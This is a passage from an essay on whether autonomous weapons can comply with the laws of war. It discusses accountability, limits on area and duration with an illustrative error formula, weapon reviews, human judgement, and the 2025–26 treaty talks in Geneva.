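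*ARMOR 2025* handled disagreement differently, by having several reviewers independently check a subset of the questions and removing those on which they disagreed. This makes the answer key more reliable, but it also removes some of the cases in which a robot would most need judgement. Drinkall avoided most such disputes by counting attacks on plainly civilian targets separately from attacks on dual-use ones, which he treated as a grey area. A machine could score perfectly on both kinds of test and still handle the disputed cases badly.

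To license a learned weapon for those cases, a state would have to write its own answer key, and so take a position on who is participating in hostilities and how much harm is excessive. Training a machine on examples doesn't eliminate that work but does reduce it, because an answer key has to settle only the cases in the test, not every case the weapon might encounter, as a complete set of rules would.

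## Leaving legal judgement to the people who use the weapon

An army that doesn't want to decide the disputed cases in advance can try to keep its weapons out of situations where they arise. If a commander checks that there are no civilians in a stretch of sea, then sends a weapon to attack warships there for one hour, the weapon doesn't need a test for who is a civilian. Some lawyers think it is a mistake to ask whether a robot could apply the laws of war, because only people and states have to comply with them.

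### Who has to comply

A missile has no legal duties. Governments are negotiating a text on autonomous weapons, and the draft recognises that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026). The campaign coalition welcomes that wording.

Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, base a legal defence of autonomous weapons on this point. People have to program such a weapon and decide to launch it. A person who programs it to commit war crimes is accountable for them. An operator commits the crime of indiscriminate attack by sending a weapon that can't tell civilians from combatants into a place where the two mix. A commander who ordered the attack, or who knew about it and did nothing, is also guilty.

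Schmitt and Thurnher were answering *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report in which Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, partly because it saw no fair and effective way to hold anyone responsible for what the weapons did. They reply that humans will always be accountable. "Always" seems too strong, because they also say that only people who knowingly use such a system, and their superiors, can be held to account. If engineers test a weapon properly, a commander uses it within its limits, and an unsuspected fault makes it destroy a school bus, probably nobody has committed a crime. The same is true when a guided bomb's steering fails, but software that selects its own targets can fail unexpectedly in many more ways.

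Although the weapon has no duties, its behaviour still matters. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac 2021), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, derives three conditions from existing law. People must be able to foresee the weapon's effects reliably, limit them as the law requires, and trace them back to whoever is responsible. An ordinary torpedo can meet all three conditions without any law programmed into it.

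### What a commander can settle before launch

A weapon can be lawful even if some uses of it are not. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of Iraq's Scud missiles in the Gulf War of 1990–91. They were too inaccurate to hit a military target in a city reliably, so firing them at cities was unlawful, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert. By the same reasoning, an autonomous weapon that can't tell a tank from a bus could lawfully attack a tank formation in remote desert. Its users would have to be able to confine it to that area, and arguably to a limited time, since few places stay empty of civilians forever.

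ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* recommends limits on the type of target, on the area, duration and scale of use, and on the setting, for example by allowing such weapons only where there are no civilians. A simplified formula shows why these limits work best together. Let f be the share of civilian vehicles or people that the weapon mistakes for targets, r the number that appear in each square kilometre per hour, A the area in square kilometres, and T the number of hours:

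Expected mistaken attacks = f × r × A × T

A narrower type of target usually lowers f, an emptier setting lowers r, and the commander chooses A and T directly. The table uses invented figures and assumes that f is 1% throughout. In the desert, one civilian vehicle appears per 100 square kilometres every ten days. On the street, one person appears every minute.

| Mission | Civilian vehicles or people encountered | Expected mistaken attacks |
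|---|---|---|
| 100 km² of desert for half an hour | 0.002 | 0.00002 |
| 100 km² of desert for three days | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 km² of desert for three days | 3 | 0.03 |
| One street for 12 hours | 720 | 7.2 |

With equally good software, the street patrol makes 240 times as many mistakes as the largest desert mission. To make as few, its software could mistake only about one person in 24,000 for a target.

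The formula leaves out soldiers who have surrendered and civilians who die beside a real target. It also uses an average, but civilians in a war often move all at once. A road that carries one car every ten days may carry four hundred on the morning after a nearby town falls.

### A ship's guns and a street patrol

Existing autonomous weapons include a broad group that defend vehicles and other equipment against incoming objects, as the ICRC (2016) notes. One of them is the US Navy's Phalanx, a gun that protects warships from missiles. Its crew can program it to fire automatically at whatever matches certain measurements, including speed and altitude. A simplified version of its instruction might be:

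Inbound(x) and Speed(x) > s and Altitude(x) < a → Engage(x)

The crew sets s and a. Radar can test every term in the rule, so the rule is complete in application, and it contains no legal words. An officer makes the legal judgement by deciding when it is safe to switch the gun to automatic, which is when nothing else in the sky is likely to match the rule.

But civilian aircraft sometimes fly near warships, and people can misjudge them. When the USS *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's computers correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. A rule that allowed the ship to fire only at descending aircraft would have spared the passengers. Leaving legal judgement to people protects civilians only if they have enough time and pay attention to the right information.

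A commander who sends a robot on patrol in a town can decide little in advance, because she doesn't know who will be carrying a rifle, who will surrender, or whether children will run into the street. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that a weapon designed to attack people in cities is unlawful in itself unless its sensors and software can distinguish civilians from combatants. Their defence of autonomous weapons therefore doesn't support using a patrol robot that can't make that distinction.

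Proportionality is harder to settle in advance than distinction, even in emptier places. Human Rights Watch argued in *Losing Humanity* that judging proportionality takes more than "a balancing of quantitative data" and that nobody could program a robot to reproduce the human judgement involved. Schmitt and Thurnher agree that machines are unlikely to assess military advantage well soon, but they think a commander could do it for them. He might decide that destroying an enemy tank generally justifies one civilian death during intense fighting, and program that limit into the weapon. He wouldn't send the weapon if he thought destroying a tank didn't justify any civilian deaths at that stage of the war.

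This is more defensible than a general formula for proportionality, because the commander chooses a number for only one kind of target in one battle. But a tank shelling his troops matters more than one parked far behind the front, and the weapon may find either. Schmitt and Thurnher therefore say that the limit must be very conservative or that people must be able to adjust it. The safest fixed limit is the number acceptable for the least important tank in the area, which will often be zero.

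### Reviewing the weapon first

Commanders rely on what others have found out about the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Schmitt and Thurnher think customary law also requires states outside the protocol, such as the United States, to review new weapons before using them.

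Legal reviewers consider how an army normally expects to use a weapon, and don't have to anticipate every possible misuse. They generally leave out proportionality and precautions, because these depend on the circumstances of each attack. A weapon that passes review may therefore still be unlawful to use in a particular attack, and the commander has to decide whether it is.

Reviewers of the desert weapon would need to predict how often it mistakes other vehicles for targets, whether it stays inside its boundary, whether it stops on time, and what it does when a sensor fails. They wouldn't need to predict which vehicle it will attack. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that using a weapon whose behaviour and effects people can't sufficiently foresee would most likely be unlawful. The ICRC (2026) wants a new treaty to ban such weapons explicitly.

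The user of even a well-tested autonomous weapon cannot be sure which specific target it will strike, or when and where, so the ICRC (2019) calls the consequences of using such weapons unpredictable. A review can reduce this uncertainty but not remove it. A commander may know that the weapon misidentifies one vehicle in a hundred, but not whether it will misidentify the next one. If the reviewers tested the weapon only in desert, its error rate may also be higher on farmland, where it could mistake irrigation pipes for launch tubes.

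The timing of reviews matters for learned systems. Schmitt and Thurnher say that any significant change to a weapon requires a new review. If a neural network kept learning from each mission, the army would have to decide which changes were significant and might have to repeat the review many times. It would be simpler to stop the network from learning after the review and save any improvements for the next version.

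### Whether the law requires a person to decide

The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that the laws of war presuppose human deliberation about killing, much as due process requires a person to consider the defendant's case. If he is right, a machine's good results could not replace that deliberation. If the law is instead concerned only with results, a commander who makes careful predictions might satisfy it.

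Boulanin and colleagues found that governments and experts disagree about whether the law regulates only the effects of attacks or also requires human beings to evaluate them. If it regulates only effects, an army may use any combination of people and machines that it expects to act lawfully. If it also requires human evaluation, some human judgement is necessary however well the machine performs. The researchers found no general answer in existing law to how much human involvement it requires.

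Additional Protocol I gives Asaro some support, since it places its duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". But its drafters wrote in 1977, when only people could plan or decide on an attack, so the wording doesn't prove that they meant to exclude machines. Even if Asaro is right, the commander may still satisfy the law by deliberating before launch. The dispute is then about how early a person may decide and how much that person must know about the attack.

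US policy requires human judgement but does not say when people must exercise it. A 2012 Defense Department directive required designers to let the people in charge of a weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It let ships and bases use supervised autonomous weapons against sudden attacks, as long as the weapons did not select people as targets. Other lethal autonomous weapons needed approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The department revised the directive in 2023 but kept both the senior review and the phrase about human judgement. Neither version requires a person to approve each target.

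### The treaty talks

In Geneva, the equivalent phrase is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The UN expert group's draft from December 2025, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), places it immediately after a paragraph that allows lethal autonomous weapons to be used only in accordance with the laws of war. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the group's chair had moved the phrase from the part of the draft on existing law to the part on obligations specific to these weapons. This move fits poorly with Asaro's argument that existing law already requires human judgement.

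The phrase could cover very different practices. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair asked delegates whether people could sometimes exercise judgement and control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said in September 2026 that it understood the text's references to judgement and control to create no standards beyond existing law and not to require constant direct human control.

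Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* takes the stricter view that earlier human input cannot replace control while the weapon is in use. It suggests that designers may have to slow some weapons to human speed. That would be reasonable for a drone that hunts trucks, but it would make a ship's missile defence useless, because the incoming missile would hit before a person could respond.

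In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch calls for two explicit bans, one on systems that target people and one on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. It objects that the draft imposes duties of control but doesn't clearly prohibit weapons that can't meet them. The first ban would be much easier to apply, because inspectors can check whether a weapon's target list includes people, whereas states disagree about what counts as control.

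The review conference of November 2026 did not settle these questions. The expert group's previous mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*. Its new two-year mandate is to elaborate an instrument, and states will decide whether to make it binding only after it is drafted. Jurist reports that the United States wanted voluntary norms, while campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding treaty or were open to negotiating one. The convention works by consensus, so a few opponents were enough to block one. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", but the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

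### When circumstances change after launch

A commander's careful judgement can go out of date while the weapon is still searching. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Suppose a commander sends a drone to hunt missile launchers in the desert for three days, and on the second day a column of refugees leaves the highway and enters the area. Someone can recall the drone only if they are watching and the radio link still works.

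The duty to cancel, read literally, might not apply to a commander who has lost contact with the weapon, since nothing has become apparent to him. An army could then reduce its legal duties by deliberately cutting off contact. Schmitt and Thurnher avoid this result by looking at the original decision to launch. They argue that the longer a weapon operates without new instructions, the greater the risk of results the commander didn't anticipate, and the less reasonable it generally becomes to have used it. A commander who expects jamming should therefore treat the launch as his last chance to exercise judgement.

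This works well for short missions. Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, and the law allows that because little can change before it lands. It works less well for a drone that searches for three days. Schmitt and Thurnher list jamming and the speed of future combat among the reasons armies will want autonomous weapons, but people are also least able to intervene in those conditions. The ICRC's demand for "timely intervention and deactivation" would therefore rule out some of the uses armies value most, unless the missions were very short.

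The commander can partly make up for lost contact by giving the weapon conditions for stopping. The 2012 US directive requires autonomous weapons to finish their attacks within the time the commander intended or, if they cannot, to break off or ask for further instructions. For the desert drone, a commander could add "stop if more than five vehicles that are not launchers appear within an hour". The drone would only have to count vehicles, not recognise refugees or decide how many deaths would be excessive, because the commander would already have decided what the count means. Like the short list of prohibitions in a minimally just weapon, a stop condition can only prevent attacks.

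Schmitt and Thurnher would go further and think it would be reasonable for a future weapon to raise its limit on civilian deaths when it detects a concentration of tanks, because destroying each tank then brings a greater advantage. An error in that calculation could kill people whom the original limit would have protected. Nobody would have weighed those particular tanks against those civilians, so part of the legal judgement would have passed to the machine, or to whoever wrote the formula months earlier. A commander who wants to keep that judgement can let the weapon lower its limit automatically but require approval before it raises it.

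With those precautions, the rule for the desert mission is still short:

Launcher(x) and InsideArea(x) and BeforeDeadline and not StopCondition → Engage(x)

The drone needs reliable software to recognise launchers, and its stop conditions cover only the changes that somebody anticipated. But it does not need a definition of "civilian" or a value for proportionality. On a street patrol, the stop conditions would have to cover surrender, wounds, ambulances, passing children and shopkeepers with rifles, so the commander would have to write out much of the law that the limits were supposed to make unnecessary.
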